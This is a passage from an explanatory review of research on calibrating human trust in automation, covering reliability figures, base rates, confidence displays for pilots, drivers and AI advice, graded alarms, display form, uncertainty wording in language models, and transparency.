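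Du and colleagues also count an experiment with simulated drones as evidence that overall success rates help. However, the paper on it, *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents* (Walliser, de Visser and Shaw, 2016), reports that people with performance information and one inaccurate drone were less accurate and checked more. They also rated the other three drones as less trustworthy, although these were always right.

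Shaw (2022), in *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration*, seems to describe the same experiment in more detail. It had 161 students, and the inaccurate drone identified targets correctly 70% of the time. Uninformed students with this drone trusted all four drones about equally. Informed students distinguished it better from the others in their trust ratings, but they did not perform better. They received both the accuracy figures and feedback after every response, so we can't tell which improved their trust.

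Distrust of one drone spread to the others, but in the milk plant, a fault in one controller did not reduce trust in independent ones. The drones were all of the same kind, and Shaw suggests that people's trust may be more specific to each machine when the machines differ.

Schuler later compared giving operators reliability figures with giving them none. Three groups of 26 students did 100 trials of the drone task with a detector whose alerts were true 67% of the time and whose silence was right 75% of the time. One group had no figures, another had the predictive values as percentages, and the third had them as frequencies. Total scores did not differ significantly. In the last 25 trials, the groups averaged 276, 280 and 284 points out of a possible 375.

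In the last quarter, 10 of the 26 students in the frequency group relied on nearly every silence, compared with 5 of those given percentages and 4 of those given no figures. Schuler reports a significant difference, but the test counted each student four times, once per quarter. In the last quarter alone, the difference could easily be due to chance.

This result suggests that good figures alone may not be enough, though the experiments made it hard for figures to help. The two predictive values were close together, so knowing them added little to a general impression that the detector was mediocre. Students without figures could also learn from the correct answer, which they saw after every trial. The officers of the Royal Majesty went more than 33 hours without any such feedback. Figures may be more useful in jobs like theirs, but these experiments didn't test that.

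### Natural frequencies

Someone who has only the hit rate, correct-rejection rate and base rate can work out what share of alarms are true by counting cases instead of using Bayes' rule. If 100 of 10,000 bags at the airport contain a threat, 95 of those set off the alarm. Of the 9,900 harmless bags, 495 also set it off. So 95 of the 590 alarms, or 16%, are true.

Psychologists call these counts natural frequencies. They make the problem easier because they already include the base rate. Saying that the alarm sounds for "95 of every 100 threats and 5 of every 100 harmless bags" also uses counts but leaves the base rate out again.

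Natural frequencies can be much easier to interpret correctly than probabilities. Schuler recounts that in 1998 Hoffrage and Gigerenzer gave 48 physicians four diagnostic problems and asked how likely a patient with a positive test was to have the disease. The physicians got 10% of the answers right when given probabilities and 46%, still less than half, when given natural frequencies. A 2017 meta-analysis of 35 articles also found an advantage for natural frequencies.

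All of this concerns people who have to work out a predictive value, which operators don't have to do if the designer can put it on the display. Frequencies may have made so little difference to Schuler's students because the students already had the predictive values in one form or another. Natural frequencies are probably most useful in training, or for a doctor who knows how common a disease is locally but has only the hit and correct-rejection rates of a new test.

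They might also have helped the students who did worst in Du's experiment. Du and colleagues acknowledge that they gave these students probabilities without a base rate. The students therefore had to estimate how common threats were before they could use the probabilities properly.

### When the base rate changes

Predictive values change with the base rate even if the detector works exactly as before, a drawback that hit and correct-rejection rates largely avoid. In an experiment on adaptation, Schuler gave five groups a detector with a hit rate of 80% and a correct-rejection rate of 60%, but made threats more common for some groups than for others.

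| Trials with a threat | Alerts that are true | Silences that are right | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 96% | 62% |
| 20% | 33% | 92% | 64% |
| 30% | 46% | 87% | 66% |
| 40% | 57% | 82% | 68% |
| 50% | 67% | 75% | 70% |

Experimenters usually make threats far more common than they are at work, because otherwise participants would hardly ever see one. A predictive value from such a test can therefore badly mislead operators. In Du's experiment, 30% of trials contained a threat, and 54% of the less reliable detector's alerts were true. If only 1% of trials had contained a threat, fewer than 3% of its alerts would have been true, while 99.8% of the trials in which it stayed silent would have contained no threat.

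Designers can convert the figures with Bayes' rule in its odds form:

odds of a threat after an alert = odds before × hit rate / (1 − correct-rejection rate)

For the airport detector, the last part is 0.95/0.05, or 19. Odds of 1 to 99 become 19 to 99, which gives the 16% from before. At a quieter airport with one threat in 10,000 bags, the odds would be 19 to 9,999, and only about 0.2% of alarms would be true. So a manufacturer can measure hit and correct-rejection rates in testing, but the predictive values on the operator's display should use the base rate where the operator works.

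This assumes that the hit and correct-rejection rates stay the same in the new setting, but they may change. A detector tested on large, clear images of threats will probably miss more threats if the real ones are small or partly hidden.

It is unclear how much harm a wrong figure does. Schuler describes a 2016 experiment in which Barg-Walkow and Rogers gave people accurate or inaccurate statements about an aid that was right 75% of the time. Over two or four days of use, the statements had no effect on compliance or reliance. This is reassuring where operators soon find out whether the automation was right, but less so where they rarely find out.

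Reliability can also decline after installation. A fall from 90% to 85% adds only one error in every 20 cases. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* points out that operators have to infer such a change from sparse and partly random errors. Someone therefore has to keep measuring the detector's reliability and update the figure on the display.

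## Does showing the automation's confidence case by case help?

Even an up-to-date reliability figure is an average over many outputs, so an operator who knows only that figure has no more reason to doubt one output than another. System confidence would help, because it is the automation's own estimate of the probability that its current output is right.

### Where the figure comes from

Many machine-learning systems produce a confidence value as a by-product. A classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, computes a probability for each category and picks the most probable one. That probability is its confidence. With two categories, the confidence can't fall below 50%, because the program would then pick the other category.

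Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, used a classifier that predicted whether a person in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year. It based each prediction on eight facts about the person, such as age and occupation. The display showed the classifier's confidence as the number of times out of 10 that it was correct on similar people.

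These probabilities can differ a good deal from the true ones, so they need to be checked. The usual check is to collect past cases in which confidence was about 90%, see whether the system was right in about 90% of them, and repeat this for other levels. Engineers call confidence that passes this check "calibrated", a word trust researchers also use to describe the accuracy of a person's trust.

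Zhang and colleagues found that their model's probabilities matched the outcomes very well, and their experiment roughly confirms this. They drew equal numbers of cases from five 10-point bands of confidence between 50% and 100%, so a calibrated model would be right in about 75% of the cases overall. Theirs was right in 75%.

Confidence helps an operator judge individual cases only if it varies with the chance of an error. Automation that is right 88% of the time could report 88% confidence in every case. Its confidence would be calibrated, but the operator would learn only its average accuracy.

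Designers can also derive confidence from the conditions in which the automation operates. In the driving simulator study *Automation Transparency*, Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues based an automated car's displayed uncertainty on visibility in fog, because fog scatters the laser pulses that such cars use to detect objects. A rule like this covers only the hazards that its designers anticipated.

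### Pilots with an icing aid

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested the effect of showing an aid's confidence case by case to instructor pilots. Thirty pilots each flew 28 approaches in a motion simulator, with a neural-network aid that helped them detect and handle ice. Fifteen knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The other 15 also received continually updated information about its confidence.

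The pilots who saw the aid's updated confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and were more likely to reverse their first response to icing when it did not work. This matters because the right recovery depends on where the ice has formed, and a response that suits ice on the wings can make a tail stall worse. These pilots also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

The reversals suggest that confidence information is useful after a decision as well as before it. If a pilot follows a diagnosis knowing it is doubtful and the aircraft doesn't recover, the pilot has good reason to think the diagnosis was wrong. A pilot who knows only how reliable the automation is on average might persist with the same response for longer.

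This is strong evidence by the standards of the field, since the participants were experts doing a realistic version of their own job. But each group had only 15 participants, and they probably encountered icing more often in the simulator than they would on ordinary flights.

### Drivers with something else to do

The driver of an automated car may not be watching the road, so a confidence display can also affect where the driver looks.

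In the driving simulator study *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction* (Beller, Heesen and Vollrath, 2013), some drivers saw an uncertain face on the instrument panel when the situation was unclear to the automation. When the automation failed, these drivers had more time left before a collision than drivers without the symbol. They also had better situation awareness, understood the automation's fallibility better, and gave higher trust ratings. Admitting weaknesses therefore does not necessarily lose a manufacturer its customers' trust.

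In the same year, Helldin and colleagues showed drivers the automation's uncertainty on a seven-bar scale. According to Kunze and colleagues, drivers who had the bars spent more time looking away from the road and doing other tasks than drivers without them, but took over faster when they had to. Designers would want this result, because a driver who knows when to pay attention can safely do something else the rest of the time.

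Kunze and colleagues got a more mixed result with 34 drivers. Each spent 20 minutes on a simulated motorway at 70 mph while doing a visual search task on a tablet. Half saw a number and an animated heartbeat that sped up from 50 to 140 beats per minute as the fog thickened. Near the end, in the thickest fog, the car prompted the driver to take over, seven seconds before it would have hit a stopped vehicle.

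Drivers with the display took over more safely. At the closest moment they were 2.8 seconds from a collision, compared with 1.6 seconds for drivers without it, and they swerved less sharply. They did not react significantly faster, so the benefit probably came from knowing more about the surrounding traffic before the takeover request. When the fog thickened, the share of time they spent looking at the tablet fell by about 22 percentage points, and most of that time went to the road instead. Drivers without the display barely changed where they looked, and their trust did not vary with visibility, although they could see the fog too. They may not have realised that it affected the car's sensors.

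The display also had drawbacks. Drivers who had it solved fewer search problems, even in clear weather, and reported more effort. Before the takeover request, they spent about 12% of their time looking at the display rather than the road. Several disliked having to keep checking it for changes. Drivers might well stop checking it on a long commute in which nothing goes wrong.

The experiment also favoured the display, because the car failed only once, when the displayed uncertainty was at its highest. The result shows what a well-timed warning can do, but the experiment didn't test how drivers would cope with a failure while the heartbeat was slow.

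### Better reliance without better decisions

In the census experiment, an early study of AI advice, Zhang and colleagues recruited 72 people online and gave each of them 20 practice cases. In each of 40 further cases, participants predicted a person's income and then chose whether to keep their own answer or use the model's. They earned 5 cents for a correct final answer and lost 2 cents for a wrong one. Half of the participants saw the model's confidence.

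Participants who saw the model's confidence chose its answer more often when confidence was above 80%, and somewhat less often when it was below 60%. Participants who didn't see it chose the model's answer at about the same rate whatever the confidence. The difference appeared even among people who had to decide whether to hand over a case without seeing the model's prediction. People shown the confidence figure therefore relied on the model more when it was more confident, as they should, but their final answers were no more accurate.

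Zhang and colleagues think this happened because people and the model found the same cases difficult. When the model's confidence was high, participants usually agreed with it already, so relying on it more changed few answers. When its confidence was low, they had reason to doubt it, but their own answers were less accurate than the model's, as they were at every confidence level.

Participants were right 65% of the time by themselves, but how much they could add to the model's accuracy also depends on which cases they get right. Suppose three people each average 65% but are good at different cases. The last row of the table shows the best result each person and the model could reach together if the more accurate of the two gave the final answer in each band.

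| Model's confidence | Model | Finds the same cases hard | Equally good at all cases | Good at the model's hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 55% | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| 60–70% | 65% | 55% | 65% | 75% |
| 70–80% | 75% | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| 80–90% | 85% | 75% | 65% | 55% |
| 90–100% | 95% | 80% | 65% | 50% |
| Average alone | 75% | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Best combination | | 75% | 77% | 82% |

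Even a good confidence display can't help operators improve on the model if they do badly on the same cases as the model. Those who are good at the model's hard cases can add 7 points, and could add more if they can also tell which of their own answers within a band are sound. A designer could find out which group their operators belong to by testing them on low-confidence cases before building the display.

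Zhang and colleagues tried to give half the participants an advantage over the model by leaving the most important fact, marital status, out of it. These participants knew the model lacked this fact. This made no clear difference, but the weaker model was right 83% of the time in testing, compared with 84% for the full model, so the extra fact can't have been worth much. With nine people in each of the eight versions of the experiment, a small benefit could also have gone undetected.

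In another null result, Fletcher and colleagues found in 2017 that confidence information did not improve detection in a sonar task. That would be unsurprising if the operator had only the same faint signal to go on as the automation. The pilots in the icing experiment had additional evidence because they could see how the aircraft responded to their last action.

### Overriding the automation with weak evidence

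Operators may also override the automation when they have little to add. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, Spain and Bliss (2009) showed 41 students simulated radar images for one second each. After most images, an aid gave its confidence that a target was present as 75%, 50% or 25%. These figures matched how often a target was present. The students then gave their own answer and learned whether it was right.

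The students reported more targets as the automation's confidence rose, which Spain and Bliss took as a sign of good calibration. But the students also made more false reports. When a clear image had no target, they wrongly reported one 26% of the time at 25% confidence and 63% of the time at 75% confidence.

An operator should accept weaker evidence for a target when one is likely, so more false alarms at high confidence are not necessarily a mistake. The students' accuracy is more informative, and we can estimate it from the averages in the paper. The last column shows what someone would score by ignoring the images and reporting a target whenever confidence was 75% and none whenever it was 25%.

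| Aid's confidence | Students right, clear images | Students right, poor images | Right by following the aid alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 70% | 64% | 75% |
| 50% | 62% | about 50% | 50% |
| 25% | 70% | 53% | 75% |

With clear images, the students' own eyesight helped when the aid was no better than chance. In the other cases, they would have done slightly better by following the aid. With poor images, they could see almost nothing useful, yet they went against the odds often enough to lose 11 points at 75% confidence and 22 points at 25%. Even with accurate confidence figures, they gave their own impressions too much weight.

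Students' view of the aid also affected how they used its confidence figures. With poor images and 75% confidence, students reported a target in 20.3 of 24 cases if the researchers had described the aid as highly advanced, but in 17.8 if it had been described as obsolete, even though the figure meant the same for both aids. This difference only just reached statistical significance.

More recent work suggests that self-confidence is part of the problem. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that an AI system had been correct about 76% of the time. After seeing its answers, they were correct only 49.8% of the time. When the AI's answer conflicted with their own, each extra point of initial confidence reduced their odds of adopting it by about 42%.

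It makes sense for people to keep an answer they are sure of if they are usually right when sure. These participants scored so far below the AI's past accuracy that it suggests they were often wrong when sure, although the experiment was small (its test statistics imply about 27 people). Showing the AI's confidence in each answer might not have solved this, because an operator has to compare the automation's confidence with their own, and either can be wrong. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) therefore studies the calibration of people's self-confidence.

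### When the displayed confidence is wrong

In the census and radar experiments, the displayed confidence was accurate. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) deliberately made it inaccurate for some participants in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*. They asked 126 people whether photographs came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants chose a city, saw the AI's choice and its confidence, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. A second experiment with another 126 people added help in judging the confidence figures.

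| | Average confidence 60% | Average confidence 70% | Average confidence 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without help** | | | |
| Adoption of the AI's advice | 40% | 57% | 70% |
| Gain in accuracy (points) | 6.5 | 11.9 | 7.2 |
| **With help** | | | |
| Adoption of the AI's advice | 45% | 59% | 46% |
| Gain in accuracy (points) | 7.0 | 12.5 | 8.0 |

Without help, participants lost 40% to 45% of the benefit they would otherwise have got from the AI when its stated confidence was ten points too high or too low. Inflated confidence led them to accept more wrong advice, and understated confidence led them to reject more correct advice. Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, even though adoption ranged from 40% to 70%.

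People in this task did have something to add to the AI's judgments. Without AI, people were right on 65.1% of these photographs. If participants started near that level, those who saw accurate average confidence finished at about 77%, better than either they or the AI could do alone. However, everyone in the experiment saw some confidence figure, so the results can't show whether accurate confidence is better than none.

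The "accurate" confidence in Li and colleagues' experiment also matched accuracy only on average. A system that showed 90% confidence in half of its answers and 50% in the rest, but was right 70% of the time in both halves, would meet the same standard even though its confidence was off by 20 percentage points every time. Well-calibrated confidence might therefore help more than this experiment suggests.

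Only 12 of the 42 people with the understated confidence figures recognised them as too low, and only 11 of the 42 with the inflated figures recognised them as too high. Participants had practised on ten photographs without learning which answers were correct, so they had little chance of finding out that the figures were wrong.

Feedback alone would not have helped much in ten cases. When a system is right with probability *p*, the share of correct answers in *n* cases typically varies around *p* by

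√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

For a system that is right 70% of the time, the standard error of its observed accuracy is about 14 percentage points after ten cases, which is larger than the ten-point discrepancy an observer would be trying to detect. After 84 cases it falls to 5 points, and a ten-point discrepancy begins to stand out from chance. An operator who sees one alert a week would need more than a year and a half to see that many, and would have to find out whether each alert was correct.

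In the second experiment, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. They also gave feedback on each practice photograph and reported the AI's accuracy at the end of practice. About three-quarters of those shown misleading confidence figures now recognised the problem. Participants with the overconfident AI followed it to fewer wrong answers, but they also rejected more of its correct ones, and their accuracy improved no more than before.

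Participants lost trust in the AI's answers as well as its confidence figures, although the answers were just as accurate as before. Average trust in the overconfident AI's predictions was 5.2 without the help and 4.4 with it. Ideally, participants would only have adjusted the confidence figures up or down by ten points. Li and colleagues suggest that people apply social expectations to computers, so that overconfidence looks like arrogance and underconfidence like a lack of skill. In Lee and See's terms, participants' trust had poor functional specificity, because they did not separate the AI's ability to recognise cities from its ability to estimate its own accuracy.

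The wording of the warning may have contributed. It gave the direction of the error but not its size, and its example of overconfidence was an AI that was 90% confident but only 70% accurate. That gap is twice the real one, so anyone who took the example literally would have discounted the AI's confidence too much. But the wording can't explain the results for the underconfident AI. The example of underconfidence was equally exaggerated and should have led people to accept more advice, yet adoption hardly rose.

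Correcting the confidence figure before operators see it is therefore better than warning them that it is wrong. The developer or owner can do this using records of far more past cases than one operator will remember.

Past records can't reveal a fault that has never occurred. On the Royal Majesty, a confidence display based on the same comparison as the position-fix alarm would have shown high confidence until the ship ran aground.

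## How does the form of a display change trust?

The experiments on system confidence displayed it as a percentage, a row of bars, an animated heartbeat or an uncertain face. Other information about automation can also vary in form. In *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, people received cues about the data behind an automated assistant's advice. One version was a sentence giving the number of sensors that had detected a target and the age of the data. Another was a graphic with one circle per sensor, bright for new data and dark for old. Both versions contain the same facts, so ideally an operator would trust the advice equally with either.

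The form of a display can change what people do even when the facts stay the same. *Engineering visual displays to influence choice in automated decision support systems* (2018) tested an aid that recommended routes. Making one attribute of the routes more prominent raised the share of people choosing the recommended route by as much as 15%. But people also chose it more often when it was worse than the alternatives, so the emphasis increased compliance without helping them tell good recommendations from bad ones. Such emphasis is therefore safe only where the automation is very reliable or following bad advice does little harm.

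### Status displays and command displays

A status display shows an operator what is happening, while a command display shows what to do about it. On an aircraft, a status display might show that ice has formed on the tail, and a command display might show the control inputs for recovering from a tail stall.

In one experiment, 27 pilots flew 20 simulated approaches with icing. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display and nine had a command display. The aid was sometimes wrong, and some icing conditions were unfamiliar. Pilots with either display handled the ice better than pilots with no aid when the aid was right, but worse when it was wrong, particularly with command displays and in unfamiliar conditions. The experimenters concluded that status displays may be preferable unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

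A pilot can check a diagnosis against how the aircraft is behaving, but to check a command in the same way, the pilot must first work out which diagnosis it assumes. People may also obey a command when they would not have acted on the information behind it. In a separate cockpit test, pilots were faster and made fewer errors with interactive electronic procedures than with paper checklists. However, they tended to react to the electronic procedures without fully understanding the problem or the consequences of their actions.

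A command includes a decision that a status display leaves to the pilot, so the two displays differ in more than form. *Transparent systems, opaque results* calls this a difference in the degree of automation, which it lists as one of four influences on how much people depend on an aid. The result fits the earlier finding that failures do more harm when automation selects actions as well as analysing information.

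Perfect reliability is probably a stricter condition than designers need. Suppose a status display gains 10 points over having no aid when it is right and loses 15 when it is wrong. A command display saves the pilot some thinking, so it gains 12 when right, but it loses 30 when wrong. If the aid is right with probability *a*, the command display is better when

12*a* − 30(1 − *a*) > 10*a* − 15(1 − *a*),

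which means that *a* must be above 15/17, or about 88%. If *a* is below 60%, pilots would do better with no aid than with either display.

Commands are easier to justify when the operator has almost no time to work out a response, because a correct command then helps much more. The icing experiment had only nine pilots in each group, too few to establish how much correct commands help and wrong ones hurt. A designer would have to measure both effects with the intended operators, including on trials where the aid is wrong.

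### Graded alarms

An ordinary alarm is either on or off, so it gives the same signal for a near-certain collision and a borderline case. A graded alarm, also called a likelihood alarm, is a simplified confidence display with two or more levels of alert that depend on how likely the problem is. In principle, an operator can respond immediately to the highest level but finish a more urgent job before responding to a lower one.

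Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested graded alarms in 1988 with people who also had a tracking task. Wickens and Colcombe report in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* that the graded alarms did not affect people's tracking but, when the tracking was difficult, improved performance on the task the alarms were meant to support. In 2002, St. John and Manes found that graded visual information made people more accurate at a search task, though it was their only task.

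Wickens and Colcombe found no general benefit from graded alarms in two experiments, each with 12 student pilots. The pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor inside a target while watching a traffic display for aircraft that would come too close, which they had to identify. A new aircraft appeared every ten seconds. The ordinary alarm was a red border around the traffic display or a voice repeating "conflict". The graded alarm added an amber border, or the word "traffic", for borderline cases.

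In both experiments, the graded alarm did not change how quickly or accurately pilots detected conflicts overall. In the first, it sped up their responses when tracking was easy but slowed them when it was difficult. Their tracking error was also about 7% larger with the graded alarm. In the second experiment, which had more false alarms and fewer misses, the graded alarm made pilots less accurate at detecting conflicts when tracking was difficult, the opposite of what Sorkin and colleagues had found.

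The alarms' record may explain this. The table, calculated from the paper's counts, gives the percentage of cases with a real conflict after each signal.

| Signal | Experiment 1, ordinary alarm | Experiment 1, graded alarm | Experiment 2, ordinary alarm | Experiment 2, graded alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full alert | 78% | 81% | 72% | 71% |
| Intermediate alert | | 48% | | 50% |
| Silence | 29% | 28% | 18% | 14% |

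Adding an intermediate alert level hardly changed what a full alert or silence meant. It gave pilots another signal to interpret, and when that signal appeared, a conflict was about as likely as not.

A more useful graded alarm would better separate true alerts from false ones. For example, if 78% of alerts are true, it might divide them into a larger group in which 95% are true and a smaller one in which 50% are. The operator could then respond to the higher level at once and check the lower one. Designers can test how well an alarm separates alerts by running it on past data before anyone builds the display.

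Wickens and Colcombe also compared spoken alerts with coloured ones. They used *d*′ to measure how well pilots told conflicts from harmless traffic. It is zero for someone guessing and rises with accuracy. In the first experiment, *d*′ was 2.14 with speech and 1.37 with colour, and speech did not harm tracking. An observer with no bias towards either answer would be right about 86% of the time at the first value and 75% at the second.

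In the second experiment, which had more alerts, accuracy was nearly the same with both, and tracking was slightly worse with speech. Neither difference was statistically clear. Speech therefore seems a good choice for occasional alerts, but its advantage may disappear if it keeps interrupting other work.

Making an alert seem more urgent can also increase compliance. In 1995, Bliss, Dunn and Fuller found this effect even when many of the warnings were false. An urgent sound suits a serious and probable danger, but using it to restore compliance with an unreliable alarm would make operators follow more false alerts.

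### Numbers, pies and faces

Studies of whether displaying uncertainty changes people's reliance on automation have had mixed results. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* suggests that the type of display might be the deciding factor. Price (2012) tested this in *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems* by presenting the same confidence levels in different ways.

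Price first measured how easily 30 people could read 11 displays, including numbers, bars, pie charts, colours, evaluative labels and simple drawn faces ranging from sad to happy. People had to identify whether each display meant 25%, 50% or 75%, either with nothing else to do or while playing a block-matching game. During the game, adding a number to a pie chart reduced the average reading time from 2.0 seconds to 1.6, although it gave people more to look at. Faces took an average of 1.9 seconds.

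Price then recruited 100 young adults to choose prescription drug plans with a decision aid. On each trial, participants had 45 seconds to find the best of 15 plans in a table and could accept or reject the aid's suggestion. One group saw the aid's confidence as a number, one as a pie chart with a number, one as an evaluative label with a number, and one as a face. A fifth group saw no confidence information.

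The type of display did not affect how much people said they trusted the aid or how they used its advice. People with no confidence display performed about as well as everyone else. Price doubted whether participants were using the confidence information at all.

Participants had good reason to ignore the confidence display, because in half of the trials Price had deliberately made the aid's confidence unrelated to its reliability. With about 20 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a modest difference. It is therefore weak evidence that all these formats are equally good. But it shows that a display can be easy to read without changing decisions, so Price recommends comparing any confidence display with no display before installing it.

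Montgomery and Sorkin had better results in 1996 when they used brightness to show how reliable each source of information was. People gave more weight to the reliable sources, possibly because the brightness was part of the information they were already looking at, so they did not have to consult a separate gauge. In the cockpit procedures test, pilots dealt with abnormal situations faster and with less workload when the display showed the state of the aircraft's systems in pictures instead of text. This does not show that their trust was better calibrated, though.

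The event that a percentage describes also affects trust. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise, System Confidence, and Image Quality on Trust* (Spain, 2009), 115 people did a radar task like the one Spain and Bliss's students did, with the same three confidence levels. Their trust was inappropriate when the system's confidence was low. Spain suggests that they judged the figure by analogy instead of reasoning about what it meant.

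Suppose that 25%, the lowest level, means that a target is present in a quarter of such images, as it did for those students. A target is then probably absent, and the figure is as informative as 75%. But someone who thinks of confidence as a colleague's certainty would probably take 25% to mean that the aid doesn't know. A display reading "no target: 75%" would convey the same probability and should be harder to misunderstand. A designer can therefore improve a percentage by attaching it to the more likely answer.

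### Realistic images, polished layouts and voices

Some display features raise trust without providing evidence of capability. Yeh and Wickens (2001) found that people trusted and relied on a target-detection aid more when its images were more realistic. Ockerman (1999) found that pilots were more likely to follow an aid's advice blindly when it included detailed pictures. Conversely, MacMillan, Entin and Serfaty (1994) found that degraded images could reduce trust in a similar aid.

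Surface features also affect trust in websites. In a 2001 survey of more than 1,400 people, Fogg and colleagues found that a site's credibility depended heavily on signs of a real organisation behind it, including a street address, staff photographs and quick responses. In other studies, people trusted websites with cool colours and a balanced layout more. A research article seemed more trustworthy with a formal photograph of its author and less trustworthy with an informal one.

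Judging by appearance is sometimes reasonable. A company with a street address is easier to hold to account, and a blurred image may mean that the automation had poor data to work with. But designers can make a display sharper or better organised without improving the automation behind it. An operator who has learned to associate clear pictures with good data would then trust the result too much.

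Designers can match the precision of a picture to the precision of the data. On the Royal Majesty, software that read the receiver's "invalid data" flag could have replaced the ship's symbol on the map with a circle that grew as the position became more uncertain. The officers would have seen the problem on the map they were already using.

A flattering label gives operators nothing they can check, but it can affect them much as a polished picture does. When Spain and Bliss presented an aid as an expert instead of a novice in their experiment, people were more likely to report targets that weren't there.

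A plain, consistent voice is the safer choice for a speech interface. Gong, Nass and colleagues found in 2001 that people trusted a speech interface more when it used synthetic speech throughout than when it mixed synthetic and human speech, so consistency may matter more than how human the voice sounds. Conversational speech could also lead people to expect human abilities that the automation doesn't have. Some researchers have suggested making a voice more or less synthetic to help calibrate trust, as one might blur an image, but this would work only if operators knew what the change meant.

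### Confidence in the text of language models

Large language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, usually answer in fluent sentences without a confidence gauge, so the wording and length of an answer influence how certain it seems.

Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, found that people overestimated the accuracy of answers when they read the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even when the answers were no more accurate. Rewording the explanations to reflect each model's internal confidence reduced this overestimation. Length, like a detailed picture, can therefore increase trust without justification, and designers should not use it to make an answer more convincing.

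Small differences in phrasing can also change how much people rely on a model. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, describe a study by Kim and colleagues in which answers that began "I'm not sure, but" reduced people's reliance on a model when it was wrong. The impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but" was less effective. Designers who use verbal hedges therefore need to test the exact words.

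A long answer may contain well-known facts alongside a doubtful one, and a single hedge or percentage can hide the difference. Villavicencio and colleagues therefore tested how finely an interface should mark uncertainty. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions, with answers from a language model that was wrong half the time. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding.

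One group saw no uncertainty information, and another saw one score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, with a score for each. The fourth saw each word shaded in red according to its uncertainty.

| | No uncertainty shown | One score | Score for each argument | Shaded words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model | 67% | 66% | 67% | 73% |
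| Confidence in own answer (1–5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |
| Correct answers | 66% | 62% | 65% | 65% |

Shaded words were meant to mark doubt, but they significantly increased agreement with the model. Agreement rose by about six percentage points whether the model was right or wrong. Since the model was right half of the time, the effects on accuracy nearly cancelled out, leaving no significant difference.

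Part of the problem may be that the shading was based on the probability the model had assigned to each word. A word can have a low probability just because a synonym would have fitted equally well, so dark shading does not necessarily mark a doubtful fact. A false statement can also consist entirely of words that were quite probable. Some participants said the shading helped direct their attention, but it is a poor substitute for an estimate of whether each claim is true.

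The single score and the scores for each argument made people less confident in their own answers but did not affect how often they agreed with the model. Scores for each argument also reduced checking. People who saw them searched the web on 25% of questions, compared with 34% for people who saw no uncertainty, and were less likely to click on the links.

This could be a sign of overtrust, but the searches suggest a more favourable reading. People who saw scores for each argument searched on 34% of the questions the model got wrong and 16% of those it got right. Most of the searches they skipped would probably have confirmed a correct answer. They accepted wrong answers about as often as people who saw no uncertainty, 52% of the time in both groups. The diagram did not improve decisions, but it may have saved effort without making them worse.

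The experiment compared three complete designs, so the amount of detail may not explain all the differences in the results. The single score appeared as a bar, the arguments as a diagram and the word scores as shading, and the scores came from different methods. Villavicencio and colleagues also chose not to select answers with good uncertainty estimates, because they wanted to reproduce the overconfidence of current methods. More accurate scores might have helped people more in any of the three forms.

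## Does explaining how the automation works improve reliance?

A confidence score can show an operator that an answer is doubtful, but not what might be wrong with it. An operator who can see which data the automation used and how it processed them may be able to find the mistake. Lee and See therefore advise designers to show how the automation works and what it is for, as well as how it has performed.

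A designer can convey the automation's purpose by describing the conditions it suits and relating them to the operators' goals. A display can convey the automation's process by showing intermediate results, the values it computes before its final output, in a form that operators understand. The letters DR on the Royal Majesty's GPS receiver were an intermediate result, since they showed that the position came from dead reckoning. But they were on a small screen in another room. A label on the main map reading "No satellite fix: position estimated from heading and speed" would have given the officers the same fact in a more usable form.

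### Capable or understandable automation

Lee and See also advise designers to simplify the automation itself. They call automation trustworthy if it performs efficiently and reliably, and trustable if it helps people rely on it appropriately. These aims can conflict, because the algorithm that performs best may be too complex for operators to follow. Lee and See suggest that simpler, less capable automation may sometimes give better results overall.

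In the earlier example of the reliance rule, the automation was right 95% of the time in normal conditions and 60% of the time in difficult ones. Suppose it is so complex that operators can't tell when conditions are difficult for it. A simpler version is right only 92% of the time in normal conditions and 50% in difficult ones, but it fails for an obvious reason, such as fog.

| Automation | Average accuracy | Can operators tell when it is likely to fail? | Best policy | Average cost per case |
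|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex | 88% | No | Always rely | 12 |
| Simple | 84% | Yes | Rely only in normal conditions | 9.4 |
| Complex, with an effective explanation | 88% | Yes | Rely only in normal conditions | 7 |

The simple automation costs less than the unexplained complex one, although it is less accurate in both conditions. If the complex automation were right more than 73% of the time in difficult conditions, relying on it every time would cost less than the simple automation's 9.4. The best option is to keep the complex automation and explain it well enough for operators to recognise when it is likely to fail, so the case for simplifying depends partly on how well explanations work.

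### Three levels of transparency

Transparency means displaying the automation's reasoning, intentions or expected results to the operator. In 2014, Chen and colleagues proposed a widely used scheme, the situation-awareness agent-based transparency (SAT) model. It has three levels, and each higher level includes the information from the levels below it.

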